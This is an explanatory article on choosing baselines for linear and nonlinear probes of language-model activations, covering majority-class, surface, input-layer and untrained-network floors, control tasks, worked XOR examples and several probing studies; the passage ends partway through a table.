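# Choosing baselines for probes of a model's middle layers

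## What a probe is and why its accuracy needs a comparison

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the internal activations of a neural network. The property might be the tense of a sentence, the truth of a statement, or which of two numbers is larger. Training changes only the classifier, not the network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable from those activations, which means only that this kind of probe can predict it from them. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's middle layers contain, and they often compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the whole network. The conclusions they can draw from this comparison depend on how both accuracies were obtained.

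### Layers, representations and outputs

A transformer, the current kind of language model, splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens, usually only the earlier ones. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its representation there. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes the activations for a prompt of T tokens, in a model with L layers and vectors of d numbers, as an L × T × d block. Layer 0 is the embedding output, the vectors before any layer has processed them. For a single token position, the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) produces 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

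After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum. This gives probabilities that add up to one, from which the next token is chosen.

"The model's answer" can mean the text it generates, a probability, or whichever of a few permitted answers has the highest logit. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations and counts whichever of the labels 1 to 9 has the highest score as the model's answer. It also trains a nine-way probe on the activations at the same token, which gives a second reading of the same model on the same question. A whole-model score measures how well the complete network does a task through its own output, so readers can interpret it only if the study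 states how it read that output.

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during its training. In a probing experiment they are frozen, so training the probe does not change them.

### How a probing experiment runs

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) probed seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their experiment shows the usual steps.

1. Choose a property with definite labels. Theirs was which of two numbers is larger when only one of them is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580.
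2. Collect labelled examples. Yuchi and colleagues generated the pairs, so arithmetic supplies the label. Other properties need human annotators or automatic tools, and the labels then contain errors.
3. Run the frozen model on each example and save the representation at one layer and one token position. Here it was the last token of a prompt that asks which number is larger and breaks off where the answer should start.
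4. Train the probe on the saved vectors, with a separate probe for each layer.
5. Test it on held-out examples, which played no part in the training.

Probes are often applied at the last prompt token. In a model that processes text left to right, this is the only prompt position with access to the entire question, and the model has not yet generated anything that could reveal the answer. The logits for the first answer token also come from the same position as the probe's input.

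The probe itself is usually linear. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the representation, A is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. Each class gets a weighted sum of the activations plus its constant, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. With two classes this reduces to a single weighted sum, so a probe on a 2,048-number vector has 2,049 adjustable numbers. Training picks the values that minimize cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Some studies put a hidden layer between h and the answer. Such a probe can pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures, and it can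 also memorize more of its training data.

A probe's measured accuracy depends a good deal on what the experimenter holds out. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* keeps all examples from one passage on the same side of the split in its main sweep. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* rescales the activations and compresses them to 16 dimensions before fitting the probe. It learns both steps from the training portion alone so that information from the test examples doesn't leak into the probe.

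Even a clean split between training and test data only tests a probe on the kind of data it was trained on. Yuchi and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the size of a number, and these did very well on the notation they were trained on. The share of variance they explained dropped to 56% when they were trained on one notation and tested on the other, and to 34% when the notations were swapped.

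In the comparison task the linear probes reached 93.5% to 98.9% on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

### Where probes came from

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a neuroscience method in which researchers train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given moment.

One of the first such studies in language processing was Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015). He trained linear classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) in seven languages to predict part of speech, gender, case, number and tense. He also reported a lower and an upper reference point for every task, which a fair number of later studies did not do.

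Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image networks and gave it its name. They compared probes to thermometers that measure at many places in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they probed. They showed the network's own error in the same plot, which was a natural comparison in their case because the probes predicted the same labels as the network.

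At about the same time, several groups turned to sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a classifier could predict a sentence's length, its words and their order from such a vector. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not usefully. That conclusion holds only relative to the classifiers that have been tried. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten properties, with 100,000 training sentences for each.

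Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the peak of this work to 2016–2019. Interest has since moved from grammar to properties like truthfulness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, and how Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes fail even on negated statements. Such a probe may have learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in its training data.

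### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold used to turn the probe's scores into labels. AUC (also called AUROC) doesn't need a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For example, a probe might score three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. The AUC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. This happens in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.89. Halving every score puts all six below 0.5, so the probe labels every statement false and its accuracy drops to 50%. The AUC is still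 0.89 because the order of the scores has not changed.

Unequal classes cause the opposite problem. If 90 of 100 statements are false, a classifier that always answers "false" has 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

The same probe can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on the other, and a study that reports AUC for the probe and accuracy for the model's answers compares two different quantities.

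### Is 87.8 a high score?

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the set-up in symbols, which makes it easier to see what a probe's score depends on. The original model f is trained on a dataset D_O to map an input x to an output y, and its score on that dataset is PERF(f, D_O). The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and is trained and tested on its own dataset, D_P. The probe's score is PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), which can change if the probe, the original model or either dataset changes.

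The two tasks may have little to do with each other. In Belinkov's example, f classifies a text as positive or negative and g predicts parts of speech. Subtracting one score from the other is tempting only when y and z are the same question, as with the two numbers.

Belinkov then supposes that a probe has scored 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Part of the answer lies in the task. Always choosing the commonest class gives 20.1% on the length task of Adi and colleagues, which has eight classes, and 50% on their two yes-or-no tasks, so 65% would mean quite different things on each. But two tasks with the same number of classes can differ just as much. The results of Conneau and colleagues happen to include two scores very close to 87.8, both from encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) trained on translation:

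| Accuracy in % | Tense of the main verb | Number of the direct object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the trained encoder | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Commonest class | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length only | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Word frequencies | 77.7 | 64.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 89.1 | 79.8 |
| Same type of encoder, random weights | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Estimated upper bound | 85.0 | 86.5 |

For object number, an accuracy of 88.0 is a decent result because it beats everything simpler by at least six points. For tense, 87.9 is lower than the score from a plain average of the word vectors the encoder received as input, and that average ignores word order. The tense score is therefore no evidence that the encoder identified the main verb.

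In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb is in the sentence's most common tense, so a classifier can do very well by predicting that tense. The corresponding figure for object number is 78.7%.

A baseline is any result that a study compares with a probe's score, and the rows of the table are different kinds of baselines. A floor is a baseline that shows what score is possible without anything the trained network has learned or computed. All the middle rows are floors, including the untrained-network baseline, which uses random weights.

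A skyline, shown in the last row, estimates the best achievable score on the probed task. For these two tasks, Conneau and colleagues had a linguist check 200 automatically labelled sentences per task and took the share of correct labels as the bound. Both probes score above it. This is possible because an estimate of 85% from 200 sentences has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and because a probe can learn to reproduce the labelling tool's mistakes. Köhn based his skyline on giving each word its most frequent label, because his classifiers saw words without their context and could hardly do better. They would assign "put" the same tense every time.

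Controls address a separate concern, that a probe's score may reflect its own learning more than the representation. The best-known control, Hewitt and Liang's control task, keeps the inputs and the label set but assigns the labels at random, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them.

### Four claims that need different comparisons

Which of these comparisons a study needs depends on the claim it makes. There are roughly four possible claims, and papers easily slip from one to another. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy. It infers that the model is already determining the truth of a statement in its early to middle steps, but the accuracy alone does not support that inference.

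The weakest claim is that the property is decodable at this layer. To support it, the probe has to be more accurate on held-out data than always guessing the most common class, and a control task should show that the probe did not reach that accuracy by memorizing. These tests leave open whether the network had to compute anything, since simple features of the text might predict the property just as well.

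Researchers may also want to claim that training put the property in the model's activations. The relevant comparisons are then with the same probe's accuracy on an untrained copy of the network and with how well the property can be predicted from the input alone. In the table, training accounts for about six of the 88 points of accuracy on object number.

The third claim is that a model contains information that its answers don't show. When Yuchi and colleagues asked their seven models which number was larger, only 50% to 70% of the answers were right, far below the probes' accuracy. But the probes had trained on labelled pairs, while the models got one worked example in the prompt. Two of the models almost always gave the second number, whatever it was. That bias lowers accuracy to chance, but the output margin, the difference between the logits of the two answers, may still have tracked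 the right answer. Supporting the claim requires scoring the whole model on equal terms with the probe.

No baseline can establish the last claim, that the model uses the property. Potts illustrates this in *Analysis methods in NLP* with a toy network that takes three numbers, x, y and z. Its middle layer has three units, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and its output copies only the second unit. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, and a probe on the third recovers z, but setting both units to zero leaves the output at 6. To find out whether a network uses what a probe recovers, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

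## Why comparing a middle-layer probe with the whole model can mislead

When a probe scores 80% and the whole model scores 60% on the same question, it is tempting to read the 20 points as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. The two scores usually come from quite different measurements, though. Five things can differ between them:

| What differs | Effect on the comparison |
| --- | --- |
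| Labels: the probe learns from labelled examples, while the model only gets a prompt | Favours the probe |
| Task: the probed property may not be the network's own task | Either way, mostly favours the probe |
| Computation: the model has further layers in which to work out the answer | Favours the model |
| Output: the model has to settle on one answer, in a format that the scoring accepts | Favours the probe |
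| Measurement: the metrics or the test examples may not be the same | Either way |

### Labels, formats and scoring

A probe learns from its labels how the task is defined, as well as how to detect the property. For example, a probe trained on annotations of emphasis in speech learns the annotators' criteria, while a prompted model has to infer them from the instructions. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a frozen language model beat the model's own answers to questions about geometric relations. Those answers improved substantially after a little fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so some of the gap may have come from the model's lack of supervision. It is hard to tell how much, because LoRA can change the representations as well as how later layers use them.

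*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) takes the opposite view of labels, arguing that the probe's training examples don't help the language model, which never receives them, and only make the probe a more precise measuring instrument. Giving the probe as few examples as the prompt contains would make it less precise without making the comparison fairer. The paper recommends training an identical probe on the embeddings to check how much of the task a probe learns by itself.

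This is right if the question is what a layer contains. But it doesn't justify treating the gap as knowledge the model fails to express, because the model's answers also depend on how well the prompt conveys the categories. In the same study, an audio model answered 39.2% of the emphasis questions correctly with the recording and 43.1% without it, while a classifier on the model's audio encoder reached 84.2%. The prompted score was lower when the model had the evidence, so it is a poor measure of what the model represents.

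The output format is easier to isolate. *MedProb* (2026), a study of models that answer medical questions about images, compares three readings. Averaged over nine pairs of model and dataset, free-text answers were right 59.8% of the time. Choosing the answer option to which the model gave the highest likelihood raised this to 64.4%, and a probe reached 78.6%. About a quarter of the 18.8-point gap thus disappeared with the free text. The paper calls the remaining 14.2 points far too large to blame on how the model generates text, which seems fair, but the probe still had labelled training data that the model lacked. The model may also favour certain options whatever the question. *Decodable but Not Actionable* corrected for such preferences by measuring them on inputs without content, and its gap narrowed but did not close. (A later section covers how to score the output fairly.)

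An early report of the mismatch shows how much can depend on scoring. In *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) studied a neural English-to-French translation system. "He made dinner" leaves open whether the speaker presents the cooking as completed or in progress, and French has a different past tense for each. They labelled sentences by the tense in a reference translation and trained a logistic regression on the system's sentence vectors. It predicted the correct tense for 90.95% of 2,000 test sentences, compared with 64.55% for always guessing the more common tense. The system's translations had the correct tense in 79.05% of cases. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the decoder, which writes the translation, loses some of the information. They thought this was probably because the regression had a single task, while the decoder also has to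 choose and order the words.

Their error counts suggest that the scoring could account for most of the difference they reported on the general test sets. About 419 of the French translations were counted as wrong, but only 143 of them used one of the two tenses where the reference used the other. The other 276 presumably contained a different tense, or a verb that the automatic scoring didn't recognize. Without those, the system chose correctly in 91.7% of cases, slightly more often than the probe. In Spanish the gap was much larger, with the probe at 87.05% and the system at 57.70%, and the researchers noticed that the system often used a third past tense that their scoring didn't cover. The same correction raises the system's score to 87.3%. The correction may overstate the system's accuracy, since the excluded sentences could be the harder ones, and a gap of four to five points remains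 on two of the three more difficult French test sets.

### An XOR example

A small example shows how the computation after a middle layer affects the comparison. A network receives two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The first layer has two units, each holding one of the bits. The second layer computes u = a + b and v = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is u − 2v.

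| a | b | XOR | u | v | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The whole network is always right, and so is a linear probe for a or for b on the first layer. A linear probe for XOR on the same layer turns the sum w₁a + w₂b + c into a probability. It does best with all three weights at zero, where it predicts 0.5 in every case and scores 50%. Its errors (label minus prediction) are then −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 down the table. They add up to zero over all four rows, over the two rows where a is 1, and over the two rows where b is 1, so no small change to c, w₁ or w₂ reduces the loss. Since the training problem is convex, no large change does either.

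A linear rule set by hand, such as "answer 1 if a + b is above 0.5", can get three of the four cases right. A trained probe can also learn such a rule if the four cases are not equally common in its training sample. Its accuracy may then be 75% even though all its probabilities are close to 0.5, so the cross-entropy is worth checking too.

A probe with a small hidden layer can compute u and v itself, so it scores 100% on the first layer. A linear probe is enough to score 100% on the second layer, because the network has already computed u and v there.

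The first layer holds both bits, which completely determine the answer. But a linear probe on that layer scores 50%, against the network's 100%, so someone who ran only that probe might conclude that the layer lacks the information.

If we replace everything after the first layer with an output that copies a, the network's output matches a XOR b only when b is 0, which is half the time. The small nonlinear probe still scores 100% because the first layer hasn't changed, so it beats the network by 50 points even though no part of the network computes XOR.

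### Why usable information can grow with depth

Information theory measures uncertainty about a label Y by its entropy H(Y), the average of −log₂ of the label's probability. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty that knowing X removes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Under the data-processing inequality, no function t of X can contain more information about Y than X does: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about a label than the input does. In the XOR network, the input and both layers all contain the full 1 bit about the label. But a layer can lose information. The second layer gives the same u and v for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the accuracy of a linear probe for a drops from 100% on the first layer to 75% on the second.

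The inequality also limits what a low probe score can mean. If the output of a single pass through the network carries information about the label, every earlier layer must carry at least as much. This applies to all of a layer's token vectors taken together, but a probe often reads only the last token's vector. The information may be at other positions until a later layer moves it to the last one.

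In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, a 2018 language model. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context, which is almost certainly true. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By this measure, a probe can't show that BERT has added any information about grammar to the raw text.

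The same paper's experiments show that trained probes fall short of this ideal reader. A BERT vector identifies its word, so it can't contain less information about part of speech than a fixed vector for that word. Yet the estimates were lower for BERT than for fixed word vectors in six of eleven languages, by up to 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data.

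Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

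I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense, but for any realistic reader it makes the message usable. The second layer of the XOR network does the same for a linear probe:

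| Information about XOR | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable by linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable by a small nonlinear probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Training a probe with cross-entropy searches for the best predictor in V, so the probe's loss on held-out data estimates H_V(Y | X). The layers above the probed layer also predict an answer from the same representation, but they form one fixed function, trained for the network's own task. That function may do things no function in V can do, and V may contain a function that predicts the probed labels much better. So neither the probe's score nor the model's score sets a limit on the other.

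### When the probe does much worse or much better

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows how misleading a low probe score can be. It studies DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and uses probes to predict the model's final answers on a multiple-choice test with four options. The best linear probe reached 31.85%, barely better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token position before it combines them, reached 87.98%. Testing only the linear probe would have suggested that the activations contained almost nothing about the answer.

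The paper also reports that an attention probe trained on random labels stayed at chance, and infers that the real probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. That inference doesn't follow, because the small nonlinear XOR probe would also stay at chance on new examples after training on random labels, even though it computes the answer itself when trained on the true labels.

A probe can score well by detecting properties of the prompt rather than the model's behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail the model's responses, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses, because the derailing prompts were more ambiguous and the model's activations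 reflected that. According to the paper, some of the remaining gap may also come from the larger model's more detailed representation of the prompt.

Hidden knowledge is knowledge that can be measured in a model's internal states beyond what any reading of its outputs shows. A probe that beats one reading of the outputs doesn't show that the model has hidden knowledge. Studies that claim hidden knowledge need stricter tests, which a later section describes.

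### Probe scores and grammar in 32 models

If probe scores reflect what models can do, models with higher scores should also perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for English syntax in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 open-weight models that ranged from an ELECTRA model with 14 million parameters to models with 8 billion.

Agarwal and colleagues trained probes to predict dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The main one, the structural probe, is a matrix B trained so that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) matches the number of links between words i and j in the tree. The predicted tree connects all the words with the smallest total distance, and the score is the share of true links that appear in it. A second probe restricts the form of the matrix, and a third predicts which word each word depends on,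 so the direction of the link counts too. The training data was about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with trees from an automatic parser as labels. They used the layer with the best probe score, which for most models was in the first half of the network.

The models' own performance was measured on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs that each differ in one grammatical point. For example, one pair contains the acceptable sentence "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and an unacceptable version with "donates". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The test uses no instructions or answer format, so neither can explain a mismatch between probe and model here.

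Agarwal and colleagues then fitted regressions that predict a model's BLiMP accuracy from its average probe score on the acceptable sentences, with one data point per model. The adjusted R² of each regression is roughly the share of the differences in accuracy between models that the probe score accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
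| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Restricted matrix | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Which word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the three probe scores predicted overall accuracy to a statistically significant degree. BLiMP's sets fall into 13 grammatical phenomena, and a probe score significantly predicted accuracy on only one of them, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even that result is weak evidence, because most models get nearly all of these pairs right and because a control probe trained to predict similarities between word vectors, a task unrelated to sentence structure, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well (adjusted R² 0.299).

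The probe's scores didn't correspond to the model's within individual models either. For four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the one link that each pair depends on, such as that between "guests" and "donate". In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the pairs. This is about how often they would agree if they were unrelated. For example, success rates of 60% and 70% would produce 54% agreement by chance. The researchers also compared the probe's trees for pairs that a model got right with those for pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had five or more models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right.

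So a tree probe's score is a poor guide to which model handles English grammar better, or to which sentences a model will get wrong. The evidence that the score is unrelated to grammatical performance is weaker. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The probe score also averages over all the links in a sentence, most of which don't matter for the pair. And it measures agreement with one annotation scheme, while a network may represent the same relations in some other way. By contrast, a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, found that models' predictions were more consistent with a property when a probe could extract it more easily.

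Agarwal and colleagues' result does not preempt the question of whether models use what the probes find, although they argue that it does. If all 32 models relied on syntactic trees to a similar degree and made their mistakes for other reasons, the regressions would look much the same. Testing whether a model uses its trees requires experiments that change the activations.

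## Baselines from the input and from untrained networks

Floors can show how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the trained network, which a comparison with the whole-model score can't. There are five common ones:

| Floor | How to build it | What a higher probe score shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority class | Always predict the most common label in the training data | The representation helps to predict the label |
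| Surface baseline | Train a classifier on word counts, character sequences or length | The probe picks up more than these features reveal |
| Input layer | Train the probe on the word vectors that enter the network | The layers add something to the individual words |
| Untrained network | Train the probe on activations from a copy with random weights | Training made the property easier to predict |
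| Random direction | Score each example by projecting its activations onto a random vector | Fitting the probe found more than an arbitrary direction would |

It makes sense to run the baselines in this order. The majority class and the surface baseline come first because they don't need the network. The random direction comes last because it checks how the probe was fitted, which matters mostly for probes trained without labels.

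### Majority class

Score the majority class with the same metric as the probe, since its accuracy looks high whenever one label dominates. If 90% of examples have the same one of five labels, always predicting that label gives a macro F1 of only 0.19. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many predictions of a label are right, and how many examples with that label the classifier finds. Macro F1 is its average over the labels.)

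If the same words recur across examples, a stricter version predicts the most common label for each word. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this for the 45 part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank. Their lookup table was right for 89.9% of words, so a probe that scores 91% on this task does little better than the table. They also tried 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with the words around it. The lookup table reached 71.6% on these, which leaves a probe much more room to improve on it. For prompts generated from templates, the equivalent baseline predicts the most common label for each template.

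### Surface baselines and harmful requests

A surface baseline should be the same kind of classifier as the probe, trained and tested on the same examples, with text features in place of activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built four such baselines to check probes that detect harmful requests.

The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both classes contain the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. One baseline used only prompt length. The others used weighted counts of words, of words and word pairs, or of sequences of three to five characters, with less weight on items that occur in most prompts. Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each classifier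 on a group it had not seen in training, so a safe prompt type and its unsafe counterpart were always held out together.

Text classifiers reached an AUC of 0.508 using length, 0.679 using single words, 0.680 using single words and word pairs, and 0.728 using character sequences. Tsatsos rightly used the best of these as the baseline, because a weak text classifier makes any probe look good. The probes on four models clearly beat it. He then trained the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and applied them to prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the task was to rank toxic requests above requests that only sound harmful. The character classifier scored 0.640 on OR-Bench.

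| Base model | Probe on XSTest | Lead over text | Probe on OR-Bench | Lead over text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

The lead shrank for three of the four models, and for Llama it almost vanished. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound alarming, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which word-count classifiers matched such probes, and both failed on new kinds of prompts. A surface baseline on a single dataset is therefore not enough. XSTest was designed to defeat keyword matching,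 so the lead there is probably close to the largest such a probe will show.

Even that lead may overstate what the network's layers contribute. The text classifier learned from about 400 prompts at a time, and it can't relate a word missing from those prompts to a near-synonym that appears in them. A language model's word vectors already reflect such similarities before any layer processes them. A baseline on the input layer would show how much of the lead comes from the word vectors alone.

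### The input layer

The input-layer baseline gives the probe the vectors from layer 0, or static word embeddings from another source, and changes nothing else. These vectors usually contain information learned in training about each word, but not how surrounding words affect its meaning. If a probe at layer 15 does no better than one at layer 0, the layers in between haven't made the property easier to predict.

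When every prompt ends in the same token, such as a colon, layer 0 is too weak a baseline for a probe that reads the last token. The layer-0 vector at that position contains no information about the question, so the probe can only predict the majority class, and any later layer will beat it. The average of the layer-0 vectors over the whole prompt is a fairer baseline, although it loses word order.

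The two representations should also have the same number of dimensions. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose word vectors have 512 numbers and whose later layers have 1,024. The probes predicted the grammatical relation between two words, and the number of training examples varied. The plain word vectors always scored below the first layer. When each word vector was joined to a copy of itself to reach 1,024 numbers, the doubled vectors scored above the first layer until the probe had about 2,000 examples. With all the training data, doubling made almost no difference (72.7% without it and 72.9% with it, compared with 85.7% for the first layer).

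A copy adds no information. The probe probably improves because each of its weights now has a duplicate that receives much the same update, so the probe learns about twice as fast. Doubling the input also weakens regularization, the penalty on large weights that many probes use to limit overfitting. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a weight w adds w² to it. Two weights of w/2 on two copies of the same input have the same effect on the prediction but add only w²/2 in total.

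The scale of the activations matters for the same reason. If one network's activations are ten times smaller than another's, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty is 100 times higher. The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples.

### Untrained networks that tag words well

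According to Zhang and Bowman, the untrained encoders in Conneau and colleagues' 2018 study beat many of the trained ones on several tasks, including recognizing which words a sentence contains. Zhang and Bowman then ran the comparison on individual words, using LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector at each step. Some had been trained on language modelling, translation or other tasks, while others kept their initial random weights. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

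The trained network in the table is the paper's best, a pair of language models trained on 63 million sentences, one forwards and one backwards. All figures are accuracies in percent, and those for the trained and untrained networks come from the first layer after the word vectors.

| Task | Share of probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
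| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, pretraining improved part-of-speech tagging by only three points. With 1% of the data, it improved tagging by 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman argue that a probe with plenty of labelled data can memorize which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag, and that a network with random weights preserves those combinations very well.

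They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a word's vector. The untrained networks beat every trained one. Their first layer was best for immediate neighbours and their second for words further away, so higher layers tend to cover more context even without training.

### Why random weights keep so much

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x, a vector of n numbers, by an n × n matrix R of random numbers. Such a matrix is almost certain to be invertible. If the weighted sum v·x predicts a property, then the probe can compute the same sum from the output of the layer:

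w·(Rx) = v·x, with w = (Rᵀ)⁻¹v

So a linear probe can do exactly as well on the random layer as on the input, provided it has enough data to find w. If the layer also shortens the vector to m numbers, R has no inverse. But by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitable random projection of N points to m dimensions still preserves all the distances between them to within a relative error on the order of √((log N)/m).

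Random word vectors are also easy to tell apart. The cosine similarity between two random vectors of 500 numbers typically has a magnitude of about 1/√500 ≈ 0.04, so they are nearly perpendicular. A probe can therefore learn a tag for each frequent word with little effect on the tags it gives other words. Zhang and Bowman's probe scored 90.2% on random word vectors, about the same as the lookup table, presumably because it had learned the same table.

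A random layer with a nonlinearity can even make a property easier to predict. Take the XOR task from the previous section, where a linear probe on the bits a and b scores 50%. Add one unit with arbitrary weights, r = max(0, 0.8a + 0.6b − 0.7), and let the probe read a, b and r:

| a | b | r | (4/3)a + b − (10/3)r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
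| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

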